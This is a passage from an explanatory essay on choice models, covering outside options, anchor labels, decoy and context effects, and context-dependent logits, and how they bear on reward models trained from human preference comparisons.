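$$P(i \text{ worst} \mid S) = \frac{e^{-u_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{-u_j}}$$

For lunches with utilities of 2, 1 and 0, it predicts that people will call the top lunch best 67% of the time and the bottom lunch worst 67% of the time, so the two answers mirror each other. We could equally suppose that people pick the best lunch, then the better of the remaining two, and call the last one the worst. This model gives the same best answers, but the bottom lunch is worst 70% of the time instead of 67%, and the top lunch 5% of the time instead of 9%. Worst answers therefore need not mirror best answers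 exactly, even when both depend on the same utilities.

The evidence about real answers is mixed. Hawkins, Marley and colleagues (2014), in *The Best of Times and the Worst of Times Are Interchangeable*, found that a single set of values could account for both best and worst answers. Dyachenko, Reczek and Allenby (2014), in *Models of Sequential Evaluation in Best-Worst Choice Tasks*, found that the two came from different processes and that the order of the questions mattered. Since the data are easy to split, it seems wise to estimate utilities separately from the best and worst answers, and to pool the data only if the estimates agree.

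Even perfectly symmetrical answers would leave the zero point unknown, because a constant added to every utility also cancels in the formula for the worst option. Alice wouldn't mind eating the lunch she names as worst, while Ben would rather not eat even the one he names as best.

### Letting people take nothing

The *outside option* is the choice to take none of the options offered. Economists often include it in models of what people buy, since shoppers can always keep their money. Give it a utility of $u_0$. Luce's formula then implies

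$$\frac{P(i \mid S)}{P(\text{none} \mid S)} = e^{u_i - u_0}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R_i = u_i - u_0 = \ln\frac{P(i \mid S)}{P(\text{none} \mid S)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for option $i$, measured relative to the value of taking nothing. Suppose that 60% of people take the first of two lunches, 10% take the second and 30% take neither. The first lunch has a reward of $\ln(60/30)$, or 0.69, and the second has a reward of $\ln(10/30)$, or −1.10. Comparing only the two lunches would have given the same gap of 1.79. The outside option adds the position of zero, which lies between the two rewards.

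It also finally distinguishes Alice from Ben. If the caterer offers each of them the three lunches or nothing, Alice will take nothing 8% of the time and Ben 64% of the time.

People do not always like the lunch they accept, however. Suppose Ben can choose from ten lunches, each with a utility of −1. He will take one of them 79% of the time, because at least one of the ten will probably appeal to him at that moment. The caterer therefore has to compare how often he chooses each lunch with how often he chooses "none", because counting how often he takes any lunch would mislead her.

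*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) applies the method to reward models. An annotator sees several answers to a prompt and can reject them all. The reward for an answer is the log-odds of choosing it over rejecting them all. Rho and Lee assume that the standard for rejection varies with the prompt, because people who want a fact are less forgiving than people who want a story. Each prompt therefore still has its own constant, as it did with comparisons, but now a score of zero marks an answer that is just good enough for that prompt. A story and an answer to a tax question may differ a great deal in quality even if they have the same score.

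Developers have sometimes collected rejections and then discarded them. Rho and Lee point out that the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset has a label for pairs where neither response is valid, but that its creators excluded those pairs before training. This is ordinary data cleaning for a model that learns only from wins and losses, but it removes the only answers in which annotators said that both responses were bad.

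Removing only some of the rejections is also harmful. A developer might do this because "none" is much more common than any other answer and the data look unbalanced. In the lunch example, discarding three quarters of the "none" answers turns shares of 60, 10 and 30 into 60, 10 and 7.5. Both rewards rise by $\ln 4$, or 1.39. The second lunch's reward goes from −1.10 to 0.29, so it now looks acceptable even though people's preferences haven't changed. Rho and Lee therefore advise against rebalancing. They say that if annotators reject most answers, the developer should improve the model that writes them.

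#### Using the zero point to withhold answers

Rho and Lee's main application is best-of-N sampling, which returns the least bad answer when every answer is bad. Generating more answers can raise the risk of accepting a bad one on hard prompts, since each additional bad answer is another chance for the reward model to make a mistake. If the model wrongly scores 10% of bad answers above zero, the chance of a false acceptance rises from 10% with one bad answer to 97% with 32.

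To keep this risk steady, they raise the threshold for acceptance as the number of answers grows. They first find prompts on which the language model almost never writes an acceptable answer, and let $F(r)$ be the share of answers to those prompts that score no higher than $r$. The threshold $\tau_N$ for N answers solves

$$[F(\tau_N)]^N = F(0)$$

The left side is the probability that all N answers fall below the raised threshold, and the right side is the probability that a single answer falls below a threshold of zero. In the experiment, the threshold was 0.60 for 16 answers and 0.75 for 32. The system generated 16 answers, stopped if the best one passed, and otherwise generated 16 more.

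Rho and Lee used simulated annotators rather than people. The task was to continue the openings of film reviews in a positive way. A small language model wrote the continuations, and a sentiment classifier scored each one from −1 to 1. Rho and Lee treated scores above zero as acceptable. For each simulated choice, they added random noise to the scores of two continuations and to a score of zero for "none", then recorded whichever came out highest. The noise was large enough that even a continuation with a perfect score would lose to "none" 27% of the time.

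Ordinary best-of-N made 104 false acceptances with one answer per prompt and 210 with 32. The raised thresholds cut the 210 to 63, a reduction of 70%. But the system also withheld far more good answers. The share of acceptable answers that it accepted fell from 95.4% to 65.7%, and wrong rejections rose from 74 to 548. Among the answers it did accept, the share of bad ones fell from 12% to 6%. (The paper describes a test on 1,000 prompts, though these counts add up to 2,000.)

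The improvement seems to come from the higher threshold. When Rho and Lee kept the two batches of 16 but set the threshold to zero, they got 225 false acceptances, slightly more than with ordinary best-of-N. They did not test a reward model trained only on comparisons, with a threshold chosen afterwards, so we can't tell how much the outside option itself contributed. The simulation also had the zero point built in. It shows that a reward model can recover such a point from noisy choices, but not that human rejections would identify one as clearly.

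#### What a rejection means

The main difficulty with human rejections is that people compare the options with what they expect to get instead. Suppose Alice knows of a café next door where lunch would be worth 1.5 to her. Her utilities for the caterer's lunches are still 2, 1 and 0, but relative to the café lunch they are 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The caterer would infer that Alice dislikes the second lunch, even though she would gladly eat it if the café were closed.

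The same applies to chatbots. Rho and Lee suggest that a customer-service system could pass a customer to a human agent when none of its answers is good enough. If annotators have this in mind when they reject answers, zero is the value of talking to the agent, and a decent answer can fall below it. If they expect the customer to get no reply, they should reject far fewer answers. A researcher therefore has to tell people what will happen if they take nothing, and keep that outcome the same throughout the study.

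People may also reject everything because the decision is hard. Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, asked people to imagine seeing a cheap Sony CD player on sale. When it was the only player offered, 66% said they would buy it and 34% said they would wait. When the shop also had a better Aiwa player at a higher but still good price, 27% chose each player and 46% said they would wait. The log-odds formula gives the Sony a reward of 0.66 in the first case and −0.53 in the second. Under Luce's formula, adding a player could only have reduced the share who waited.

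One way to avoid this is to offer a single option against nothing, so there is no conflict between options to resolve. This is the earlier one-item question with an empty box instead of the cookie.

### Judging one answer at a time

An *anchor label* is a judgement of a single option against a fixed standard, such as good or bad. Developers can train a language model directly on these labels or use them to supply information that comparisons lack. For example, Fang and colleagues use two anchors to fix the constant and the common multiplier that comparisons leave undetermined in their Gaussian model.

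The proof is short. Choose two thresholds, $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that the utility of an answer at a given moment reaches each of them. For an answer with average utility $r$ and noise level $s$,

$$q_1 = \Phi\left(\frac{r-\tau_1}{s}\right), \qquad q_2 = \Phi\left(\frac{r-\tau_2}{s}\right)$$

Now let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the values at which the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$ equals $q_1$ and $q_2$. This gives two linear equations, $r - \tau_1 = s z_1$ and $r - \tau_2 = s z_2$. Subtracting one from the other removes $r$, and the solution is

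$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1$$

Since the thresholds differ, $z_1$ and $z_2$ differ too, and there is exactly one solution for every answer.

Suppose the thresholds for "not bad" and "good" are −1 and 1. If an answer is rated at least "not bad" in 84% of judgements and "good" in 16%, then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = -1$, so its average utility is 0 and its noise level is 1. If another answer is rated at least "not bad" in 84% of judgements but "good" in 50%, its average utility is 1 and its noise level is 2. The lower threshold alone would not distinguish these two answers. A model that fixes the noise level in advance, as Bradley–Terry does, needs only one threshold.

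Fang and colleagues train a reward model on two objectives. The first rewards the model for predicting what share of annotators prefers each answer in a pair. The second, which has a tenth of the weight, rewards it for predicting whether a single answer falls below both thresholds, between them or above both. In simulations where the researchers knew the true averages and noise levels, the model with anchors recovered both. It still did better than the Gaussian model without anchors when the researchers replaced up to 40% of the anchor labels with wrong ones.

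On real data, how much anchors helped depended on the model and the dataset. The researchers trained models on comparisons from several public datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of pairs in which one answer is known to be better. With a three-billion-parameter language model and the MultiPref dataset, the Bradley–Terry model got 71.7% of pairs right and the Gaussian model 73.2%. Adding anchors raised accuracy to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on where the labels came from. With eight billion parameters and the HelpSteer2 dataset, the Gaussian model reached 88.2% without anchors, and the versions with anchors scored between 87.6% and 88.8%.

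Fang and colleagues got these labels from models rather than people, because most preference datasets contain no suitable judgements of single answers. An existing reward model, Skywork, and two DeepSeek language models scored every answer. This makes the gains hard to interpret. Skywork apparently gets 93.1% of RewardBench right by itself, so a model trained with its labels may improve because it is learning from a better judge, whether or not the anchors solve the mathematical problem. The DeepSeek results are less open to this objection, because some models trained with the weaker DeepSeek judge's labels scored higher than the judge itself, which got 81.7%. But the models without anchors had no access to the machine scores, so a Bradley–Terry model trained with the same labels would have been a fairer comparison.

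The thresholds raise a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know what people find acceptable. Fang and colleagues set them at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the machine scores, so a quarter of the answers in the training data count as bad and a quarter as good, however good or bad the answers are overall. If the caterer labelled her lunches this way, she would get the same labels from Alice's ranking as from Ben's. Percentiles fix the constant, which is all the proof requires, but at a point unrelated to whether anyone would rather have the answer than go without.

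The scores also reflect the researchers' choices about what counts as quality. Each DeepSeek judge rated answers from 1 to 10 on six qualities, and safety made up 10% of the total. An answer rated 1 for safety and 10 for everything else would score 9.1 out of 10, which could easily put it in the top quarter.

Human annotators could supply anchors that locate the zero point if the lower threshold were a question such as whether they would rather send the user this answer or no answer. The upper threshold could be any stricter standard, such as whether they would send the answer without changes. Annotators would differ in strictness, as they do with numerical scores. The researcher can measure this by having every annotator judge a few of the same answers, and by showing some of those answers twice.

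## Testing whether the other options change the choice

Most formulas for inferring Alice's likes and dislikes assume that the odds of her choosing one lunch over another stay the same whatever else is on the menu. If the odds change, the caterer will infer a different utility for turkey each time she adds a lunch, even though Alice likes turkey as much as before. The caterer can test this assumption before she fits a choice model. Psychologists have named three ways it can fail.

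### Attraction, compromise and similarity

Suppose the caterer's menu has two lunches. The eggplant lunch costs $12, and people rate its taste 8 out of 10. The turkey lunch costs $8, and they rate its taste 6. Each gets half the orders. The caterer then adds a third lunch, which psychologists call a *decoy* if it is meant to shift choices between the other two.

| Effect | Lunch added | Change between eggplant and turkey |
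|---|---|---|
| Attraction | Ham, rated 5, for $9 | Turkey gains, because it beats ham on taste and price, while eggplant beats ham only on taste |
| Compromise | Lobster, rated 10, for $16 | Eggplant gains, because it is now the middle option |
| Similarity | Courgette, rated 8, for $12 | Turkey gains, because courgette takes most of its orders from eggplant |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, write all three effects as corrections to an option's utility. Option $i$ has a value of its own, plus a correction for each other option in the set, plus one for each pair of other options, and so on:

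$$u_i(S) = v_i + \sum_{k} v_i(k) + \sum_{k,l} v_i(k,l) + \dots$$

Attraction is a positive correction to turkey's utility when ham is present, and similarity is a negative correction to eggplant's utility when courgette is present. Compromise needs a correction that depends on a pair of other options, since eggplant is in the middle only if turkey and lobster are both on the menu. If every correction is zero, the formula reduces to fixed utilities.

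### Why fixed utilities cannot explain a gain

De Peuter and colleagues illustrate attraction with an invented choice between holidays. Offered trips to Paris and London, both with free coffee, 70% of people choose Paris and 30% choose London. A travel agent then adds a third trip, identical to the London one but without the coffee, and the share choosing London with coffee rises to 40%.

Luce's formula can't produce this. It keeps the odds between Paris and the better London trip at 7 to 3, so if that trip gets 40%, Paris must get 93%, and the shares add up to more than 100%.

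Changing the noise doesn't help either. Suppose a person's liking for a trip at any moment, $U$, is a fixed utility plus a random error, and the errors don't depend on which trips are on offer. Call the trips $P$, $L$ and $L'$, where $L'$ is London without coffee. For $L$ to win among the three, it has to beat both of the others at that moment. Whenever it does, it would also have won against Paris alone:

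$$P(L \mid \{P, L, L'\}) = \Pr(U_L > U_P \text{ and } U_L > U_{L'}) \le \Pr(U_L > U_P) = P(L \mid \{P, L\})$$

London with coffee can therefore get at most a 30% share once the third trip is added. This property, that adding an option never raises the share of an existing one, is called *regularity*. The proof doesn't require the errors to be logistic, or even independent across trips. It also covers a group of people with different utilities, as long as the same group faces both menus, because the inequality holds for each person and so for their average.

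Stable preferences could still produce a gain like London's if people learned something from the extra trip. They might infer from seeing two London trips that the agency knows London well, which would be a good reason to choose London.

### Five tests

The broadest test is whether the odds between two options stay constant across option sets. The caterer could randomly give some customers a menu with ham and others a menu with lobster, then compare the odds between eggplant and turkey. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55% in the share choosing eggplant over turkey, she needs about 1,600 orders for eggplant or turkey from each menu. To detect a three-point shift, she needs about 4,400. She also has to balance the decoys, because if better decoys tend to lie closer to one option and worse decoys closer to the other, ordinary attraction can look like a separate effect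 of how good the decoy is. Cao and Tsetsos (2022) point out this problem in *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice*.

If the odds shift, Luce's formula is wrong, but Alice's utilities may still be fixed. On days when she fancies vegetables, both eggplant and courgette appeal to her more, so their error terms are correlated, which is enough to produce a similarity effect.

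A failure of regularity is stronger evidence, because fixed utilities can't explain it unless the menu changed what people knew or who was choosing. The caterer needs a baseline menu without the decoy to test for one. The shoppers who put off buying a CD player more often when a second good player was on sale violated regularity.

Choices between pairs can also show that a model doesn't fit, without any menu of three. If Alice chooses eggplant over turkey 73% of the time, and turkey over tuna 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts she will choose eggplant over tuna 88% of the time. If she does so only 60% of the time, the model is wrong, but the order of her preferences still holds. If she chooses tuna over eggplant more than half the time, her choices form a cycle and no single ranking fits them. She may be judging each pair on a different feature, such as taste for one and price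 for another.

In a group, a cycle can arise even if everyone is consistent. Suppose one person ranks the lunches eggplant, turkey, tuna, another ranks them turkey, tuna, eggplant, and a third ranks them tuna, eggplant, turkey. Two of the three prefer eggplant to turkey, two prefer turkey to tuna, and two prefer tuna to eggplant. But there is a limit to how strong such a cycle can be. Each person's ranking can agree with at most two of those three preferences, so

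$$P(\text{eggplant over turkey}) + P(\text{turkey over tuna}) + P(\text{tuna over eggplant}) \le 2$$

In this example the sum is exactly 2. If all three probabilities were 73%, the sum would be 2.19, which no mixture of consistent people could produce.

Researchers can also ask the same question twice, reversing the order of the options the second time. Random changes in people's answers probably come from noise and weak preferences, whereas a tendency to favour whatever is on the left shows that position matters. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a classic experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people judged four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Balancing the order makes the effect of position easy to remove. Suppose annotators choose an answer 80% of the time when it is on the left and 60%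 when it is on the right. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41. Their average, 0.90, estimates the gap in utility, and half their difference, 0.49, estimates the advantage of being on the left.

Finally, the caterer can compare choices with ratings. If Alice chooses turkey over eggplant but rates eggplant higher when she tastes each lunch alone, then something, perhaps the difference in price, matters more to her when the lunches are side by side. Agreement between her choices and ratings doesn't rule out an effect of context, since an earlier context can distort both in the same way.

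### Choosing between houses

In *A map of decoy influence in human multialternative choice*, Dumbalska, Li and colleagues (2020) tested an unusually wide range of decoys. They recruited 233 people online and analysed the 189 whose answers were clearly not random. Participants first guessed the monthly rent of 500 houses from photographs, which measured how good each house seemed to each person.

The researchers then gave the houses new rents and showed participants three at a time. Participants picked the best deal and then the second best, and earned more if their choices matched their earlier guesses. Each set included a modest, cheap house and a better, expensive one, with rents in the same proportion to their quality. The third house could have any combination of ten quality levels and ten prices, so it was sometimes much worse than the other two and sometimes much better.

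The attraction and compromise effects both appeared. Preferences between two houses shifted by about 3 to 5 percentage points depending on where the third lay relative to them. A third house that was clearly *better* than one of the two had the reverse effect, pushing people towards the other. The similarity effect did not appear (p = 0.65), and Dumbalska and colleagues note that others have also found it weak or absent.

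These shifts are small. Participants chose the expensive house over the cheap one about 70% of the time, even though the design was meant to make them equally attractive. A decoy that raised this to 75% would increase the estimated utility gap by 0.25. For comparison, a gap of 1 makes someone choose one lunch over another 73% of the time. An observer could safely ignore an error of this size when one option is far better, but it might reverse the estimated order of two nearly equal options.

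People who showed a strong attraction effect also tended to show a strong compromise effect (a correlation of 0.72), and a single pattern accounted for about 95% of the variance in the full map of decoy positions. So someone who finds an attraction effect in their own data should probably expect a compromise effect too, and may not need a separate correction for each.

Effects in other experiments have been larger, though the samples were often smaller. In *The neural correlates of the decoy effect in decisions*, 16 people chose between gambles. In 57.3% of choices, they took the gamble that the decoy was meant to favour. They took the competing gamble in 40.8% and the decoy itself in about 1%. Individual effects ranged from 7 percentage points below a 50% baseline to 22 points above it. Dumbalska and colleagues say that researchers still disagree about how reliable the named effects are,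 partly because many studies have been small and each researcher decides where to put the decoy.

Two other designs are worth copying. *Attraction to similar options* tailored pairs of lotteries to make each person nearly indifferent between them, because small shifts are easiest to see there. It repeated each basic question eight times with slightly different numbers so that people couldn't just remember their answers. In *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice*, people saw three gambles for eight seconds, after which one disappeared and they had two seconds to choose between the others. The gamble that disappeared could therefore influence the choice without being chosen itself.

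### Values learned in one set and used in another

Options can also affect later choices in which they are no longer available. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) had 60 people learn about abstract symbols by trial and error. The symbols always came in the same pairs. In one pair, the better symbol paid €1 with probability 75% and the worse one with probability 25%. Another pair had the same probabilities but paid only 10 cents. Two other pairs had losses of the same sizes. Afterwards, people chose between symbols in every possible combination, without seeing the results.

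The better symbol from the 10-cent pair was worth 7.5 cents on average, and the worse symbol from the €1 pair was worth 25 cents. But across all the new combinations, people chose the 7.5-cent symbol 71% of the time and the 25-cent symbol only 41% of the time. They also tended to choose the 7.5-cent symbol when the two were paired. People seem to have learned, in part, how good each symbol was compared with the other in its original pair. That was all they needed to choose well within those pairs, but it led to worse choices when the pairs changed.

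Even if the choices between these two symbols were consistent, an observer who saw only those final choices would infer utilities that rank the symbols in the wrong order for someone who wants money. The same could happen with Ben if he had always seen turkey next to something worse and soup next to something better.

Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, followed this up with eight experiments and 500 people. They compared several rules for how people might rescale a reward, and the results favoured one that places it within the range of its set:

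$$\text{relative value} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

If an option's value is scaled to the range of its set, an option worth 50 points gets a relative value of 1 in a set running from 14 to 50, and 0.5 in a set running from 14 to 86. As this formula predicts, people chose the 50-point option less often when it had been the middle option of the wider set. They also kept some information about absolute value, since they preferred options worth 86 to options worth 50 even when both had been the best in their sets. The formula isn't quite right, because people treated middle options as almost as bad as the worst ones.

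In these experiments, people's explicit ratings agreed closely with the values the researchers inferred from their choices, so asking for ratings instead of choices would have reproduced the distortion. Agreement between the two measures, which would normally be reassuring, therefore doesn't rule out distortion here.

#### Repetition as another explanation

Other researchers accept the pattern but explain it differently. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, suggest that people get an internal reward for picking the best option available, on top of the money. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, propose a simpler explanation, that people come to prefer whatever they have already chosen many times. The better symbol in a pair is usually the one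 people have picked most often, so the earlier experiments couldn't easily separate the two explanations.

Wagner and colleagues collected new data from 351 people. In one task, a symbol that won 70% of the time was paired with a much worse one, and another symbol that also won 70% of the time was paired with a slightly worse one. People picked the better symbol more consistently when the difference was large. When they later chose between the two 70% symbols, 73% of people preferred the one that had been paired with the much worse symbol.

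The researchers then ran a version in which people saw the low-contrast pair 50 times and the high-contrast pair only 30 times. If people learn only relative values, the high-contrast symbol should still have had the advantage, but only 29% chose it. This is good evidence that repetition matters, but it doesn't rule out that people also learn relative values. The researchers also had not registered their predictions in advance.

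The basic preference for the high-contrast symbol has also not always been clear. When people in Wagner and colleagues' study saw only the result of the symbol they had chosen, 63% preferred the high-contrast one, which could be chance (p = 0.08). In *Implicit Counterfactual Effect in Partial Feedback Reinforcement Learning*, 65–66% of people showed a similar preference the first time they chose, but the preference was no longer statistically significant over all four repetitions.

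The right precaution in reward learning depends on which of the two explanations is correct. If people learn relative values, the observer should show them each option in several different sets. If repetition is the cause, it would help more to make sure people have had similar practice with every option before comparing the options.

### Annotators who do not notice a swap

Wu used a trick called *choice blindness* to test how well annotators understood their own choices. He recruited 50 people online and asked each to pick the better answer in 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons. They then explained their choices for about half the pairs. For four of the 20 pairs, the page asking for an explanation showed the answer they had *rejected*, under a heading that identified it as their choice.

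People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant, who had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, was shown the other answer and praised it as "specific and accurate". People's reasons fitted the answer on the screen in only 21% of swaps, and fitted the answer they had originally picked in 34.5%. Most of the remaining explanations were too vague to match to either.

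Wu concludes that the way researchers elicit preferences shapes the data that reward models learn from, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. The annotators had recorded their choices before the swap, and ordinary annotation would have kept those choices. They had to recognise a text from memory, without the other answer beside it, and some may have noticed something odd and said nothing. Wu would have needed to ask the same questions again to test whether the original choices were unstable, and to change the options to test whether those choices depended on the alternatives.

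A separate experiment in the paper shows why a reward model's accuracy is an unreliable way to detect unstable choices. When Wu reversed 30% of the training labels at random, the accuracy of the smaller of two reward models fell by only 4.5 percentage points.

De Peuter and colleagues say that context effects may not appear in the questions used for preference learning. Researchers could test this directly with chatbot answers by taking a short answer and a more detailed one, then adding a worse version of one of them, chosen at random. Annotators would rank all three, and the researchers would compare how often the short answer ranked above the detailed one in the two cases. Annotators usually see only two answers at a time, so there is no third option on the screen to affect their choice, but the answers they saw earlier could still change what seems good.

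### Different people, different tastes

Suppose half of an office always prefers vegetables and the other half always prefers turkey. When the choices are eggplant and turkey, each gets 50% of the orders. When the caterer adds courgette, the vegetable lovers split evenly between the two vegetable lunches, and the shares become 25% eggplant, 25% courgette and 50% turkey. The odds of eggplant to turkey have fallen from 1:1 to 1:2. This looks like a similarity effect, although nobody's opinion of either lunch has changed.

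Differences in taste can also hide an attraction effect. If the caterer adds ham, the people who switch to it will mostly be those who like meat, which lowers turkey's share relative to eggplant. An attraction effect would raise that share, so the two could cancel out.

Pooling can even produce an apparent failure of regularity if different people see different option sets. Suppose some travellers are London fans, who choose London over Paris 80% of the time, and the rest choose it 20% of the time. If one traveller in six is a fan, London gets 30% of the choices. Now suppose a website shows the extra London trip mainly to people who have searched for London, so that one in three of those who see it is a fan. London with coffee then gets 40% of their choices, even if the extra trip changes nobody's choice. Data from real shops and recommendation systems are especially prone to this problem,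 so the observer should assign option sets at random.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study a general version of the problem. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is, what day it is, or whether the instructions were to prefer helpful answers or harmless ones. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its users, most of whom come from well-off families and don't want to read about grants for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms the few who need them.

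They prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on pooled comparisons ranks options by *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the other options:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ over } b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all the options. The result assumes unlimited data in which every pair is equally likely to come up.

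The Borda count scores each option by its average win rate against the others, so adding an option can reverse the learned order of two existing ones. Suppose three annotators rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. If the data contain only A and B, A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher score. With C included, A beats each of the others 60% of the time, for an average of 60%. B beats A 40% of the time but always beats C, for an average of 70%. The reward model then scores B above A, even though no annotator's ranking has changed.

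To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. On HH-RLHF, which combines judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, the models predicted wide ranges where the two goals conflicted. But a wide range doesn't show what the hidden context is. By their definition, hidden context includes one person's random errors as well as disagreements between people, and a wide range could come from either.

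#### Following the same person across menus

To tell a mixture of tastes from a real context effect, the observer has to follow the same people from one option set to another. In the divided office, the vegetable lovers never order turkey on either menu and the turkey lovers never order anything else, so the odds shift only for the office as a whole. If the other lunches affected people's choices, the odds would shift for individuals too.

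De Peuter and colleagues used two datasets, only one of which allows the same person's choices to be compared across option sets. In a study of hotels, each participant chose once, from one of six option sets. In the house study, each participant made many choices with different third houses. Dumbalska and colleagues could therefore measure each effect within a person and then average over everyone, so their results can't be due to some participants liking cheap houses and others liking expensive ones.

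Asking people to rank every option also helps. If people rank by fixed utilities, the share who put one option above another shouldn't depend on what else they are ranking, however much their tastes differ. In the divided office, for example, half the people put eggplant above turkey whether or not courgette is on the menu.

It is much harder to tell whether a particular person shows a context effect. If someone answers a question eight times and the options are evenly matched, the share of times they pick an option has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, several times larger than the shifts in the house study. The caterer would do better to measure how each customer's choices change and average the changes across customers. This would show whether menus affect her customers in general, but not whether they affect Alice.

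## Fitting a model that separates value from comparison

If the caterer finds that menus change what her customers choose, she needs a choice model that allows for this. To separate value from comparison, she has to assume that something stays the same from one menu to the next, and limit what the menu can change. Without those restrictions, she could give each lunch a separate utility on every menu, equal to the logarithm of its share of the orders there, and Luce's formula would reproduce any set of shares exactly. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the *universal logit*, a model due to the economist Daniel McFadden. But she would learn nothing from it about what people value, and she couldn't use it to predict orders from a new menu.

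### Letting the menu change the weights

Many choice models describe an option by its *attributes*, such as taste and price, and make its utility a weighted sum of them:

$$u_i = \sum_a w_a x_{ia}$$

Here $x_{ia}$ is the value of attribute $a$ for option $i$, and $w_a$ is the weight the person puts on that attribute.

In a model by Bower and Balzano (2020), which De Peuter and colleagues use for comparison, the weights never change, but people consider only the $k$ attributes that vary most within the option set:

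$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{a \in T(S)} w_a x_{ia}\right)}{\sum_{j \in S} \exp\left(\sum_{a \in T(S)} w_a x_{ja}\right)}$$

$T(S)$ is the list of those $k$ attributes. Suppose $k$ is 1, and Alice is choosing between the eggplant lunch (taste 8, $12) and the turkey lunch (taste 6, $8). Price varies more, so she considers only price and favours turkey. If the eggplant lunch cost $8.50, taste would vary more and she would favour eggplant. Which attribute varies more depends on the units, since prices in cents would always vary more than ratings, so the observer has to put the attributes on a common scale first.

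The *context-dependent random utility model* of Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019) does without attributes. It amounts to the first two terms of the formula that Zhang and colleagues use for context effects, an option's own utility and the corrections for single other options:

$$u_i(S) = v_i + \sum_{k \in S,\, k \neq i} v_i(k)$$

The utilities and corrections stay the same from set to set, but the corrections that apply can differ. Ten lunches need 10 utilities and 90 corrections, and a hundred lunches need 9,900 corrections, though a simplified version reduces the number. The model is practical for a caterer with a short, recurring menu, but she can't use it to predict how people will respond to a lunch she has never offered.

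Tomlinson and Benson's *linear context logit* (2021) can handle new lunches, because it uses attributes. The average option in the set changes the weights. In the form that De Peuter and colleagues give,

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{\exp\big((w + A\bar{x}_S)^\top x_i\big)}{\sum_{j \in S} \exp\big((w + A\bar{x}_S)^\top x_j\big)}$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ lists the average attributes of the options on offer. Each number in the table $A$ sets how much the average of one attribute changes the weight on another attribute, or on itself. The base weights $w$ and the table $A$ stay the same in every set.

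#### An example with taste and price

Suppose Alice's weight on taste is always 1 per point, while her weight on each dollar is −1 plus 0.05 times the average price on the menu. An extra dollar then lowers a lunch's utility by 0.50 when the average is $10, but by only 0.40 when it is $12, perhaps because everything looks expensive anyway.

Take the eggplant and turkey lunches again, then add either a lobster lunch (taste 10, $16) or soup (taste 4, $4):

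| Menu | Average price | Weight on a dollar | Eggplant | Turkey | Third lunch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggplant and turkey | $10 | −0.50 | 50% | 50% | none |
| With lobster | $12 | −0.40 | 32% | 21% | 47% |
| With soup | $8 | −0.60 | 21% | 32% | 47% |

With lobster on the menu, for instance, the utilities are $8 - 0.4 \times 12 = 3.2$ for eggplant, $6 - 0.4 \times 8 = 2.8$ for turkey and $10 - 0.4 \times 16 = 3.6$ for lobster. Luce's formula converts these utilities into shares. If the weight had stayed at −0.50, all three lunches would have had a utility of 2 and equal shares.

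A caterer who fitted fixed utilities to the lobster menu would conclude that Alice likes eggplant more than turkey, by 0.4. She would conclude the opposite from the soup menu. The linear context logit fits all three menus with one set of numbers.

But she can't tell from it which lunch Alice "really" prefers. The base weight on a dollar, which applies when the average price is zero, is −1, and this makes turkey better than eggplant by 2 units. If the caterer had recorded prices as differences from $10, the same model would make the same predictions with a base weight of −0.50, and the two lunches would be equal. De Peuter and colleagues standardise the attributes before computing utilities, so their base weights apply to a set of average options. This convention is sensible, but any other would fit the choices equally well.

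#### Why pairs are not enough

A further ambiguity arises if people only ever choose between two options. Let the prices be $p_i$ and $p_j$. In the example, price contributes this much to the difference in utility:

$$\left(-1 + 0.05\,\frac{p_i + p_j}{2}\right)(p_i - p_j) = \left(-p_i + 0.025\,p_i^2\right) - \left(-p_j + 0.025\,p_j^2\right)$$

The right-hand side is the difference between two fixed utilities. So if Alice's weight on price depends on the average price, she will choose from pairs exactly like someone with fixed utilities who minds an extra dollar less on an expensive lunch than on a cheap one. Fixed utilities can also explain the whole model's choices from pairs whenever $A$ is symmetric, meaning that average taste affects the weight on price just as much as average price affects the weight on taste.

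Adding a third lunch, lobster, separates the two accounts. Fixed utilities predict that people will still choose eggplant and turkey equally often, at 24% each, while the context effect predicts 32% for eggplant and 21% for turkey. Annotators who judge chatbot answers usually see only two at a time, so if a context model fits their choices better than a weighted sum does, the reason could still be that their utilities are curved.

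### Adding corrections for combinations

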